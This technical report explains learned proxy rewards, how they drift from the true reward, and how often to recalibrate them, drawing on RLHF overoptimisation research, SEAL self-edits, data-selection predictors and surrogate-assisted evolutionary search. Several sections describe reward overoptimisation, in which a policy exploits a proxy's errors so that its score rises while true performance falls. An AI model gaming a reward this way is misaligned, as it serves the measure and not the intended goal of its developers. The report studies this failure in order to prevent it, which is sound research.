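# Learned proxy rewards and how often they must be recalibrated against the true reward

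## What a learned proxy reward is and why it drifts

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. Some rewards are quick to compute, as when a program checks a sum against the right answer. In other tasks, a single score may require an expert's careful reading, a long simulation or, for language models that edit their own weights, a complete fine-tuning run. Training can require a hundred thousand scores, so developers collect a limited number, fit a faster model to them and train against that model's scores instead. These scores are a learned proxy reward. They tend to be accurate on outputs that resemble the model's own training data and less accurate on others, so the proxy can drift from the true reward as training changes the system's outputs.

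The *true reward* is the measurement itself, such as an expert's grade, a simulation result or the score after fine-tuning. A *label* is one such measurement of one output, or one comparison of two outputs. The *proxy reward* is the output of a learned model that estimates the true reward with fewer resources. The *policy* is the model or search procedure that produces the outputs, and training pushes it towards higher reward. *Recalibration* means collecting fresh labels and changing the proxy to fit them, and the *recalibration interval* is the number of training steps, generations or labels between recalibrations.

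The measurement called the "true" reward is not entirely accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that people who label outputs may choose ones that only appear to match what they want. A proxy that reproduced these labels perfectly would make the same mistake, and more labels of the same kind would not correct it.

### The basic loop

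Most schemes for keeping a proxy accurate are variations on four steps:

1. Sample outputs from the starting policy and buy labels for them.
2. Fit the proxy to those labels.
3. Train the policy against the proxy for some number of steps.
4. Sample outputs from the policy as it now stands, buy labels for these, refit the proxy and return to step 3.

The outputs in step 4 are *on-policy samples* because they come from the current policy, not an earlier one. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran such a loop on a small language model that wrote short stories, using a much stronger model in place of the human expert. They trained against the proxy until the expert's grades began to fall, then stopped, gathered new written feedback and updated the proxy.

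Step 4 exists because of *drift*, the growing disagreement between the proxy and true reward on the outputs that the policy now produces. When drift goes far enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets a higher proxy reward even on new examples, but that reward no longer tracks the goal.

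Recalibration in this report's sense differs from calibration in statistics, where a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the responses that a calibrated reward scores at 0.8 should be correct (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*). A proxy can be statistically calibrated without ever being recalibrated in this report's sense. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who were testing their own company's model, fitted two calibration parameters once, on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, and then froze them while a small language model trained against the resulting reward. The probabilities stayed fairly accurate on the changing policy's answers, except on problems that the starting model mostly failed, where the average stated probability was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. Statistical calibration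 also does not guarantee a useful reward. A model that gave every output the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank any two of them.

The literature mixes the two meanings. In Gao and colleagues' paper, "recalibration" means rescaling the proxy scores after the experiments ended. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls a proxy "miscalibrated" when it has fallen behind a changing policy, and corrects this by updating the proxy at every training iteration.

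### Fitting preferences and measuring movement

Labels often come as comparisons: a person reads two outputs and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the proxy means adjusting its scores until the choices people made become as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A refitted proxy may therefore be on a different scale from its predecessor, and a jump in average score at the update is not evidence of progress. Gao and colleagues handle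 this by shifting each proxy's scores so that the starting policy's average is zero.

The model also makes assumptions about human preferences, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the score difference affects the choice, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who judges it. Real preferences often violate these assumptions.

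Researchers measure how far a policy has moved with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output that the new policy produces, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours outputs that the starting policy almost never produced. Many training schemes subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

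*Best-of-n* sampling, a simple form of optimisation, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a fair measure of how far a policy has moved within one training method but a poor one for comparing methods.

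### Why high scores are overestimates

Some of the disagreement between proxy and true reward appears before the policy has changed, because training favours whatever scores highest. Suppose a model writes 100 stories, an expert would give each of them exactly 60 points out of 100, and the proxy's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The story with the highest proxy score will then show about 73 points on average but still be worth 60, because choosing the highest score selects the proxy's largest overestimate.

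The effect is smaller when the stories differ in true quality. The table uses the same proxy errors but also varies the true rewards around 60, again with a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of true rewards | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 60 | 13 |
| 5 | 78 | 69 | 9 |
| 10 | 88 | 82 | 6 |

The figures follow from a result that Gao and colleagues prove for errors of this kind. The real share of the winner's lead equals the variance of the true rewards divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Decision analysts call this overestimation of the winner the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm by simulation that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

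Selection of this sort makes the proxy overestimate the true reward, but it cannot by itself produce overoptimisation. As long as the errors behave as in the example, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward, although the expected true reward rises by less than the proxy score. But when Gao and colleagues measured the true reward during training, it rose and then fell. They attributed the fall mainly to the policy leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered. In their analysis of periodic retraining, fresh labels reduce the damage from leaving that region but not the damage from selecting on noise.

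### Three sources of error

A learned proxy can diverge from the true reward because it was initially trained on too few labels, because the policy has shifted, or because the true reward has changed. Each cause calls for different labels, but a designer cannot identify the cause from the disagreement alone.

A shortage of labels is the simplest cause of error in a proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences barely better than chance, regardless of the proxy's size. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not help, but using four times as much data did. Almost any additional labels improve such a proxy, including more from the starting policy. An early recalibration may therefore appear to correct drift when it has only made up for having too few labels at the start.

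A proxy can also become inaccurate because the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length: if longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, so it can be very wrong on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. One of the paper's test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence many human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives in the ordinary way. Once reinforcement learning optimised for speed, the correlation broke down and commute times ended up worse than under the base policy. More labels of ordinary driving would not have revealed this, because the labels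 have to cover the current policy's behaviour.

The true reward can also change, at least when it is a person's judgement. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, and included one unchanged idea in both. That idea's two ratings agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). Between the rounds, the team fitted an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44, and correcting for each person's shift left no gain.

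The title claims more than the data support. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that expert ratings are noisy than that standards moved in one direction. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a more specific mechanism, "criteria drift", in which people grading a language model's outputs revise their criteria as they read. When that happens, old labels become wrong as well as incomplete, and someone has to regrade some of the old outputs. Repeating a fixed item in every round, as Zhang and colleagues did, is an easy way to check for this drift.

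### Four choices for the designer

Anyone running the loop has to decide when to recalibrate, how many labels to collect each time, which outputs to label, and whether a fixed schedule or a measured signal triggers the update. The interval can be anything from a single training step to the whole run. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), research is shifting from fixed reward models towards updating reward and policy together. A fixed labelling budget can be split into a few large rounds or many small ones, but very small rounds may leave the proxy as poorly informed as before. The outputs sent for labelling are drawn from a *query distribution*. The default is to sample on-policy outputs at random, and the alternatives concentrate on outputs where the proxy seems least certain or most mistaken.

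Updating a proxy only when measurements show it has drifted, rather than on a fixed schedule, takes labels for the measurements as well as the updates. In one version of their method, Ye and Benton checked for overoptimisation every 50 training steps with 100 expert grades, and updated the proxy only when the grades had dropped. These checks and the choice between candidate proxies used most of the labels in that version. In another version, with a more robust proxy, they updated every few hundred steps without waiting for signs of overoptimisation, and the exact interval made little difference within a reasonable range.

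Evidence from a neighbouring field also favours a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining rules for small classifiers on streams of changing data, with a cap on the number of retrainings. When the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat two triggered rules under both sudden and gradual change, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. One trigger, an error threshold, used most of its retrainings in response to noise before any change had occurred. The other, a statistical change detector, missed gradual change. The triggered rules did better than the fixed schedule only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

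The comparison with proxy rewards is loose. Dasari's triggers received the correct answer for free at every step, which made their task easier than it would be with expensive labels. But a data stream changes regardless of the classifier, while a policy moves towards the proxy's mistakes, so a signal that catches this early might be very useful.

### An illustration of the trade-off

A simple model shows how the cost of labels and the speed of drift might set the interval. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the loss from using an outdated proxy is zero just after an update and grows by a with every training step, and that an update costs c in the same units. With an update every T steps, the cost of updating comes to c/T per step and the average loss to aT/2, so the average total cost per step is

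c/T + aT/2

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2c/a). With c = 8 and a = 0.01, the best interval is 40 steps, at a cost of 0.4 per step. If labels become four times as expensive, the interval doubles to 80 steps. If drift becomes four times as fast, it halves to 20. Stock managers have used the same formula since 1913 to decide how much to order at a time. The cost is not very sensitive to the choice of interval. With the original values of c and a, updating every 20 or every 80 steps costs 0.5 per step, a quarter more than the optimum.

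In practice, the designer doesn't know the value of a. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the best retraining frequency as unknown and finding it as one of the problem's main difficulties. The model also assumes that drift is smooth and the loss grows linearly. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If the loss grew that way too, the best interval would grow with the cube root of the label cost, so quadrupling that cost would lengthen the interval by only about 60%.

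The assumption that drift is reversible is more doubtful. In the formula, each update returns the loss to zero, as if a new proxy could undo whatever the policy had learned from the old one. Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to reverse, and the step at which it began varied considerably between runs. If part of the damage stays, each late update does more harm than the formula includes, and an interval of 40 steps is too long.

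## Rewards that cost a training run

In some tasks, the only way to score an output is to train a model on it. Suppose that a language model writes notes on a text, and that the notes are good if the model knows more after training on them. To find out, someone has to train a copy of the model on the notes and then test the copy. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that works this way. Its main experiments run the full measurement every time, so they have no proxy to recalibrate. But they do show how much compute this kind of label takes. SEAL's true reward also changes whenever the model's weights do, so a proxy for it could go out of date even if the notes stayed the same.

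### The two loops

SEAL's outputs are *self-edits*, pieces of text that determine how the model trains next. In the main experiment, a self-edit is a list of implications of a short passage. Training runs as one loop inside another:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate self-edits.
2. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains on one candidate. The training uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest alone.
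3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the candidate's reward.
4. In the outer loop, the original model trains on the successful candidates, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.

The outer update starts from the original weights, so it does not directly carry over what the copies learned, but it does make the model better at writing its own training data.

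In its general form the reward is binary. For a self-edit SE, a test τ and a model with weights θ,

r(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if training on SE improves the model's performance on τ, and 0 otherwise.

Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, but found the training unstable. A binary reward makes the outer loop simple because candidates that score 0 drop out of the update, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates that score 1, a method known as ReST-EM. For the passages, they used a stricter rule and counted only the candidate with the highest accuracy, out of five for each passage, as a success.

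A change in the weights affects both which edits the model writes and how much any given edit helps, but the update ignores the second effect. The researchers could not differentiate the reward with respect to the weights, so they treat it as a constant within each update and measure it again in the next round.

### What a round costs

Zweiger and colleagues report that evaluating one self-edit in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds. By comparison, a reward model needs only one pass through a network, and a checkable answer may need only a text match. One round of SEAL tests five edits for each of 50 passages, with three random seeds per edit, for a total of 750 inner training runs. The round takes about 6 hours on two Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 29 seconds per run.

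If a label is one edit's accuracy averaged over its three seeds, a round produces 250 labels. The outer loop trains on only 50 of those edits, so each training example requires 15 training runs. At the same rate, a training process that needed 100,000 scores would take 800 hours, or 33 days, even with one seed per score.

These results come from small models and short texts. VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* reports that the expanded version of the paper found larger models to be better at adapting themselves in this way. Each inner run also takes more compute with a larger model, so the reward takes the most compute to calculate for the models on which the method works best.

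### What SEAL achieved

The passages and questions come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the 974 test questions correctly without seeing the passages. Training on the passages themselves raised accuracy only to 33.5%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, training on self-edits raised it to 47.0%.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that gain. Adding implications that the model wrote before any outer-loop training already gave 39.7%, so the two rounds added 7.3 points. SEAL also scored slightly higher than the 46.3% from using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but the difference is about seven questions out of 974, too few to show that either is better.

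A second test trained the model on all 200 test passages at once. SEAL's edits reached 43.8%, against 41.0% for the untrained model's implications, so the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8. The reward had measured only training on one passage at a time, which made it a proxy for training on all 200 that took less compute, and part of the improvement carried over.

The researchers also varied the instruction that asks for the self-edit. The table gives accuracy on single passages, in per cent.

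| Instruction | Before reinforcement learning | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Rewrite as questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Asking for a long list beat two rounds of reinforcement learning on the default instruction. In the example the paper prints, reinforcement learning had also made the edits much longer. But length is not a reliable substitute for the reward, because the very long lists started out worse than the long ones. A predictor fitted to short lists would probably keep rewarding length even when longer lists are worse, as in Gao and colleagues' example.

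The second round helped much less than the first for three of the five instructions. It added 0.3 points to the rewrites and 0.6 to the very long lists, but the long lists lost 0.6. Each round took 750 runs.

In a separate experiment on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the self-edit was a training recipe that specified which transformations to apply to the examples, the learning rate and the number of passes. A small model tried 15 recipes on each of 11 training puzzles, which took two to three hours on one processor. On eight new puzzles, 29 of its 40 recipes led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 before reinforcement learning. The researchers had picked puzzles that a good hand-made recipe could solve, so the result reflects the choice of recipe and is weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole.

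### Why the same edit needs a new reward

An expert's grade for a story stays correct when the policy starts producing different stories, unless the expert's standards change. In SEAL, the label for an output can become outdated even if the output's text doesn't change.

How useful a self-edit is depends on the weights of the model being trained on it. A list of implications that gives the date of a treaty helps a model that doesn't know the date, but adds little to one that does. The way a model responds to training can also change, so it may learn more or less from the same text than before.

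Zweiger and colleagues describe this in terms of reinforcement learning, where a reward depends on both the state and the action. Here the state is the pair (C, θ), the passage and the current weights, although the model that writes the edit sees only C. A reward stored from an earlier round was measured on weights that have since changed. They therefore sample new edits from the current model in every round and score them on that model.

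With ordinary drift, a designer can add new labels to the old ones and fit the proxy to all of them. But if the reward depends on the model's weights, old and new labels may conflict, because the same passage and edit now have two different scores. The designer then has to give the older labels less influence on the fit or drop them.

A small experiment could test how fast labels expire. Each outer update in SEAL takes only ten gradient steps (two passes over 50 examples in batches of ten). A researcher could take ten passages from the first round, with all five edits for each, and train on each edit again starting from the second round's weights. With one seed, that is 50 runs, or about 24 minutes. If the best edit for each passage stayed the same, the old labels would still work for SEAL even if every accuracy had shifted, because SEAL uses them only to pick the best of five candidates.

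Freezing the weights used for scoring would remove the problem. Zweiger and colleagues mention a variant in which a teacher model writes the edits and a separate student trains on them. If every evaluation started from the same student, each edit would have a fixed expected reward and its label would stay valid. Only the ordinary drift from changes in the teacher's edits would remain. But the teacher would learn what helps that particular student, and the labels would lose their value once someone replaced the student.

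Continual learning makes the problem worse. If the model keeps each inner update, its weights change after every passage. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a sequence of passages and found that accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. SEAL scores each edit only on the passage it came from, so its reward doesn't reflect this loss. A reward that did would depend on everything the model had learned so far, and would take more compute with every passage added to the test.

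### What a predictor would need, and what it could save

A learned proxy for SEAL would take the passage and the self-edit as input and estimate the accuracy after training. It would also need some information about the model's current weights, but feeding in billions of weights directly is impractical. One option is to leave them out and refit the proxy as they change. Another is to supply summaries that take little compute, such as the model's current accuracy on the questions or the probability it assigns to the edit's text. These would show what the model has already learned, but probably not how it would respond to training.

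If a good predictor exists, each round could measure the true reward for only 10 of the 50 passages and predict it for the other 40. The round would then take 150 inner runs instead of 750, or 1.2 hours instead of 6.

Getting a good predictor is the harder part. Five edits for one passage give ten pairs to compare, so a fully measured round yields 500 comparisons. If Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons applied here, the first four rounds would need full measurement, which would take 24 hours. SEAL's main experiment ran for only two rounds, too few to benefit. In a run of 20 rounds, the predictor would cut the total from 120 hours to about 43.

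The threshold is a rough guide because it comes from a different task. Accuracies give more information than wins and losses, but the ten pairs from one passage overlap, so they give less than ten separate comparisons would.

How long labels stay valid matters more than the exact threshold. If they last L rounds, the stock of valid comparisons levels off at 500L when every passage is measured and at 100L when only one in five is. Keeping 2,000 valid comparisons therefore requires labels that last four rounds with full measurement, or 20 with partial measurement. A predictor for SEAL could fail even if it were refitted often, because its labels might expire faster than partial measurement replaced them.

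A simpler way to save time is to use one seed instead of three, which cuts a round from 6 hours to 2 and keeps the reward current, though the reward would be noisier. The test passages have about five questions each. If the training passages have a similar number, accuracy from a single seed would come in steps of 20 points, and the five candidates would often tie.

### Fresh rewards and falling accuracy

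A follow-up to SEAL shows that measuring the true reward in every round does not guarantee progress. In SEAL, people wrote the instruction that asks for the self-edit. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote both the instruction and training settings such as the learning rate. In each round, the model proposed five instructions and carried out each one three times on each of 50 passages, which made 750 self-edits to evaluate.

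One version gave the model no information from earlier rounds, and the other showed it an archive of the two best and two worst instructions so far. For comparison, the team also ran two of SEAL's fixed instructions. The team used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and left the original passage out of the training data, whereas SEAL's released code includes it. The table gives percentage accuracy on 200 test passages, with margins of error of about three points for most entries.

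| Outer-loop updates so far | Fixed: implications | Fixed: rewrite | Model's own, no archive | Model's own, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The model's own instructions never beat the best human one. With the archive, they got off to a very poor start, which the researchers attributed to an excessive learning rate. They recovered and came close to the best human instruction after two updates, then declined.

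The rewrite column is the most informative about recalibration. Accuracy fell by almost ten points over four updates even though the team measured every reward afresh on the current weights, so stale labels cannot explain the fall. Cheong and colleagues suggest that repeated training on the winning rewrites favoured shorter, safer ones that left out facts the questions asked about, and the rewrites did get shorter. They also list other possible causes, including settings tuned for an older model and the choice to train on the top two candidates instead of one. If a learned proxy had supplied the rewards, its designers might well have blamed the proxy and collected more labels, but a fall in true performance is not enough to show that a proxy needs updating.

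The labels also became less informative because, in both versions, the five instructions in each round grew more alike. With the archive, their textual similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, and by the fourth round they all used the same training settings. A predictor fitted to these later rounds would learn very little about other kinds of instructions.

The archive may have held stale rewards. The team seeded it with four instructions and their accuracies from SEAL's published results, which came from a different model, a different grader and training data that included the passage. The two best, at 49.4% and 49.3%, stayed at the top of the archive throughout. Cheong and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to the absence of pressure towards novelty, and they may be right. But SEAL's default instruction scored 39.7% in the original work and only 20.3% in the new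 setting before any updates. The second-best seed was the long version of that instruction, so its score may have been far too high for the new model. Retesting the four seeds on the 50 training passages would have taken 200 runs, about a quarter of one round.

### Predictors of training value in data selection

Choosing training data for language models involves the same kind of reward, since the value of a piece of data is how much a model improves by training on it. Researchers have trained predictors of that value.

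*MATES* (2024) describes one for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The label is an example's *influence*, meaning how training on it affects the model's performance on a separate reference set. The predictor is a small "data influence model" that estimates this from the example alone. Every U training steps, the procedure does three things:

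1. It measures the influence of each example in a held-out set, using the main model as it stands at that point.
2. It fine-tunes the influence model on these new measurements.
3. It scores the training pool with the updated influence model and selects the data for the next U steps.

Until the first update, the main model trains on a random selection. Measuring every U steps takes about T/U rounds over T steps, so doubling U halves the number of labels.

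MATES refits its predictor because the main model changes, and the value of each example changes with it. The measured examples come from a fixed held-out set, and the pool that the predictor scores does not change in response to it, since no policy is learning to write examples that exploit its mistakes. MATES therefore isolates the problem that SEAL's reward would pose for a proxy from the ordinary drift that SEAL would add. It also takes the first of the two options described above, giving the predictor no information about the main model's weights and accounting for changes in them only through refitting. Each refit uses only the latest measurements, but it starts from the predictor's previous state, which retains some of the effect of older ones.

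*MATES* also adds random noise to the scores before choosing examples, and a temperature setting controls how much the noise matters. The noise spreads the selection beyond the top scorers and reduces the harm from examples whose value the predictor has overestimated.

CLIMB (2025) chooses the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. It alternates between small training runs and fitting a predictor of mixture quality to their results, so each round recalibrates the predictor. As long as every small run starts from the same weights, its result stays valid, so the predictor can accumulate results across rounds, which MATES cannot do. CLIMB's weakness is that a mixture that suits a short run of a small model may not suit a long run of a large one.

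Work on fine-tuning has added ways to limit how much training relies on the predictor. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) fits a proxy to true rewards and uses it to produce extra training examples for the agent that selects the data. In one version, the proxy is a group of four small neural networks. The agent learns from their average estimate only if the four estimates are close, and gives that average half the weight of a true measurement. It also discards each estimate after at most four episodes, so outdated estimates do not build up.

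Disagreement between networks is a useful warning of unfamiliar inputs, but it offers little protection against outdated labels, because four networks fitted to the same old measurements will tend to agree on the same wrong answer. If the reward depends on changing weights, both the true labels and the estimates need expiry dates.

The same paper's other version, CLIMB-Disc, uses a single network. At the end of training, it rescores every data selection it has visited and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Rescoring takes almost no compute and updates old estimates. But picking the highest prediction favors selections whose reward the proxy overestimates, so it would be safer to measure the true reward of the top few before choosing.

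*Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (2026) takes a more recent approach, which fits no predictor and replaces repeated fine-tuning with prompting. It places groups of the selected examples in the model's prompt and uses the resulting accuracy as the reward, measured on a small weighted sample instead of the full validation set. The reward is meant to rank sets of data correctly, not to reproduce their exact scores after fine-tuning. The paper reports that prompting showed the same trends as fine-tuning when the number of examples in the prompt varied. The method has no fitted labels that could go out of date, and if it were run on the current weights, the reward would change as they did.

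A prompting test would not work for SEAL. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model understands the passages when they are in the prompt but cannot reliably answer the questions without them. The test would therefore give the raw passage one of the highest scores, but training on the raw passage improved accuracy by only 0.8 points. For the ARC puzzles, the self-edit is a list of training settings, which have no effect when placed in a prompt.

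## Engineering design with costly simulations

An airflow simulator gives the same turbine blade the same score every time, so its labels stay valid, unlike SEAL's, and only ordinary drift remains. A single three-dimensional airflow calculation can take more than ten hours on a high-performance computer (Jin, *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, 2005), and a search may need thousands of them. Engineers therefore had good reason to study the problem early, and by around 2000 researchers were asking how often a search that runs on a proxy should return to the simulator.

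Most of these searches use evolutionary algorithms, which make randomly altered copies of a few parent designs, score the copies, and keep the best as the next parents. Each round is called a generation, and a search runs for dozens or hundreds of generations.

### False optima

A *false optimum* is a design that scores best on the proxy but is not an optimum of the true reward. *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions* (Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff, 2002) found that evolutionary search converges to a wrong answer when the proxy has false optima. The result resembles overoptimisation in language models.

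Two of the three researchers, Jin and Sendhoff, describe the experiments in a patent application, *Approximate fitness functions* (2002). They replaced the simulator with two standard mathematical test functions, Ackley and Rosenbrock, so that they could compute the true reward instantly. Lower values are better on both functions, and the best possible value is zero. Ackley has many local minima. Rosenbrock is smoother, and a search easily gets near its minimum but has trouble locating it exactly.

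Jin and Sendhoff trained a small neural network as a proxy for the two-dimensional Ackley function. They used 600 points from an earlier search, much as a company might reuse data from an old design project. Those points covered the space unevenly, and the network had a false minimum near (1, −4). A new search on the network went straight to that point, where the true value is about 9. The real minimum is zero, at (0, 0). The same thing happened with the Rosenbrock function and 150 points.

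Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima from both two-dimensional functions. The same approach failed in 12 dimensions, where Jin and Sendhoff added 450 random points to 1,000 existing ones. The network fitted its training data well, but the search still converged to the wrong place. A rough calculation suggests that the added points were too sparse. On a grid, 150 points in two dimensions give about 12 values along each axis, while 450 points in 12 dimensions give fewer than two. No practical number of labels collected in advance would cover such a space, so the labels have to come from the points the search visits.

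### Which designs go to the simulator

The remedy is *evolution control*, which uses the true reward for part of the search. In individual-based control, the simulator scores some candidates in every generation and the proxy scores the rest. In generation-based control, the simulator scores every candidate in some generations and none in the others. Generation-based control suits a company with many processors, which can run a whole generation of simulations at once.

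Jin and Sendhoff tested individual-based control on the 12-dimensional functions, with 12 candidates per generation and ten runs per setting. They varied how many candidates got a true evaluation, how they chose those candidates, and whether they retrained the proxy on the new labels during the search.

| Function | Candidates sent for true evaluation | Proxy retrained during search | True evaluations needed, out of 12 |
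|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | Random | No | 9 |
| Ackley | Best by proxy score | No | 8 |
| Ackley | Best by proxy score | Yes | About 6 |
| Rosenbrock | Best by proxy score | No | 6 |
| Rosenbrock | Best by proxy score | Yes | 5 |

"Needed" here means needed to converge on a good solution. Scoring the winning design accurately took far fewer true evaluations. On Ackley with retraining, two per generation were enough to make the reported score correct, but the design was still well short of the optimum. A proxy can therefore score the current best design accurately and still be a poor guide to better ones.

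These shares are high. A method that sends half of all candidates to the simulator can at best halve the computing time, and it would be useless for a training run that needs 100,000 scores from an expert.

How the search uses the proxy's scores also matters. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) compared four kinds of individual-based control on ten-dimensional functions, with 1,200 true evaluations per run. *Pre-selection* was the most stable. In this method, the search generates 24 candidates instead of 12, discards the half that the proxy scores worse, and gives the remaining 12 a true evaluation before any can become a parent. A bad proxy may still cause good designs to be discarded, but no design becomes a parent because of a false score.

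The "best by proxy score" method in the table lacks this protection, because candidates without a true evaluation can still become parents. On the easiest function, a simple bowl, it was the only one of the four methods compared by Gräning and colleagues that did not significantly outperform a search without a proxy. On Ackley, pre-selection beat the search without a proxy in almost all of its 20 runs, while the other methods' results varied widely. On Rosenbrock, none of the four helped significantly when the network had a fixed structure, which the researchers thought might be too small for that function.

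Gräning and colleagues trained the proxy on only the 50 most recent evaluations. The older labels were still correct, but they described regions that the search had left, and a small network fits one region better than several. This resembles the expiry of labels in MATES, although the reason is different. A later variant by Ma, Fei and colleagues, in *Update-based Evolution Control*, uses even newer labels, estimating some candidates from the true scores of others in the same generation. It outperformed other control strategies on their benchmarks, with and without noise in the true scores.

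### Letting the error set the frequency

Early work on generation-based control used a fixed interval. In one scheme that Jin and Sendhoff describe, the search sent its best candidate for a true evaluation every 50 generations and then retrained the proxy. The proxy misled the search when the true function was complicated. This is weak evidence against fixed schedules, since one true evaluation every 50 generations is very little data whether or not the interval is fixed. A better reason to doubt them, given in Jin's survey, is that the proxy's accuracy can vary a lot during a search, and a fixed frequency can cause strong oscillations when the errors are large.

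Jin and Sendhoff therefore proposed a frequency that depends on the proxy's recent error. They divide the search into cycles of fixed length and let η be the number of generations in a cycle that get true evaluations. At the end of each cycle, they set

η_next = η_min + ⌊(E / E_max) × (η_max − η_min)⌋

E is the proxy's error on the candidates the simulator has just scored, calculated from the squared differences between predicted and true scores. E_max is the largest error the designer will allow, and the brackets mean rounding down. The minimum is usually 1, so that every cycle gives some information about the error.

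Suppose that a cycle lasts six generations of 12 candidates, η can range from 1 to 5, E_max is 20, and η is now 3. One cycle then works like this:

1. The proxy scores three generations and the simulator scores the other three, which takes 36 simulator runs.
2. The algorithm compares the 36 true scores with the proxy's predictions and finds an error of 12.
3. It retrains the proxy on the new scores.
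4. It calculates 12/20 × 4 = 2.4, rounds down to 2 and adds the minimum of 1, so η stays at 3.

If retraining reduces the error to 6 in the next cycle, the sum is 1.2 and η falls to 2, or 24 simulator runs. If the search then reaches unfamiliar designs and the error rises to 18, η rises to 4, or 48 runs. An error above E_max would raise η above its maximum, so a practical version needs a cap.

This rule is attractive because checking requires no extra runs. The same 36 runs select the parents, supply the training data and measure the error, whereas the expert checks in Ye and Benton's triggered version required additional labels. The rule also relies on the search moving in small steps, so that the error in the last cycle is a fair guide to the error in the next. Jin and Sendhoff therefore advise against long cycles.

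They also weight the labels when they retrain. Their evolutionary algorithm generates new candidates using a covariance matrix, which holds a running estimate of the directions in which mutations have succeeded. They give the most weight to labels in the region where the next candidates will probably fall, and drop labels whose weight is below a threshold.

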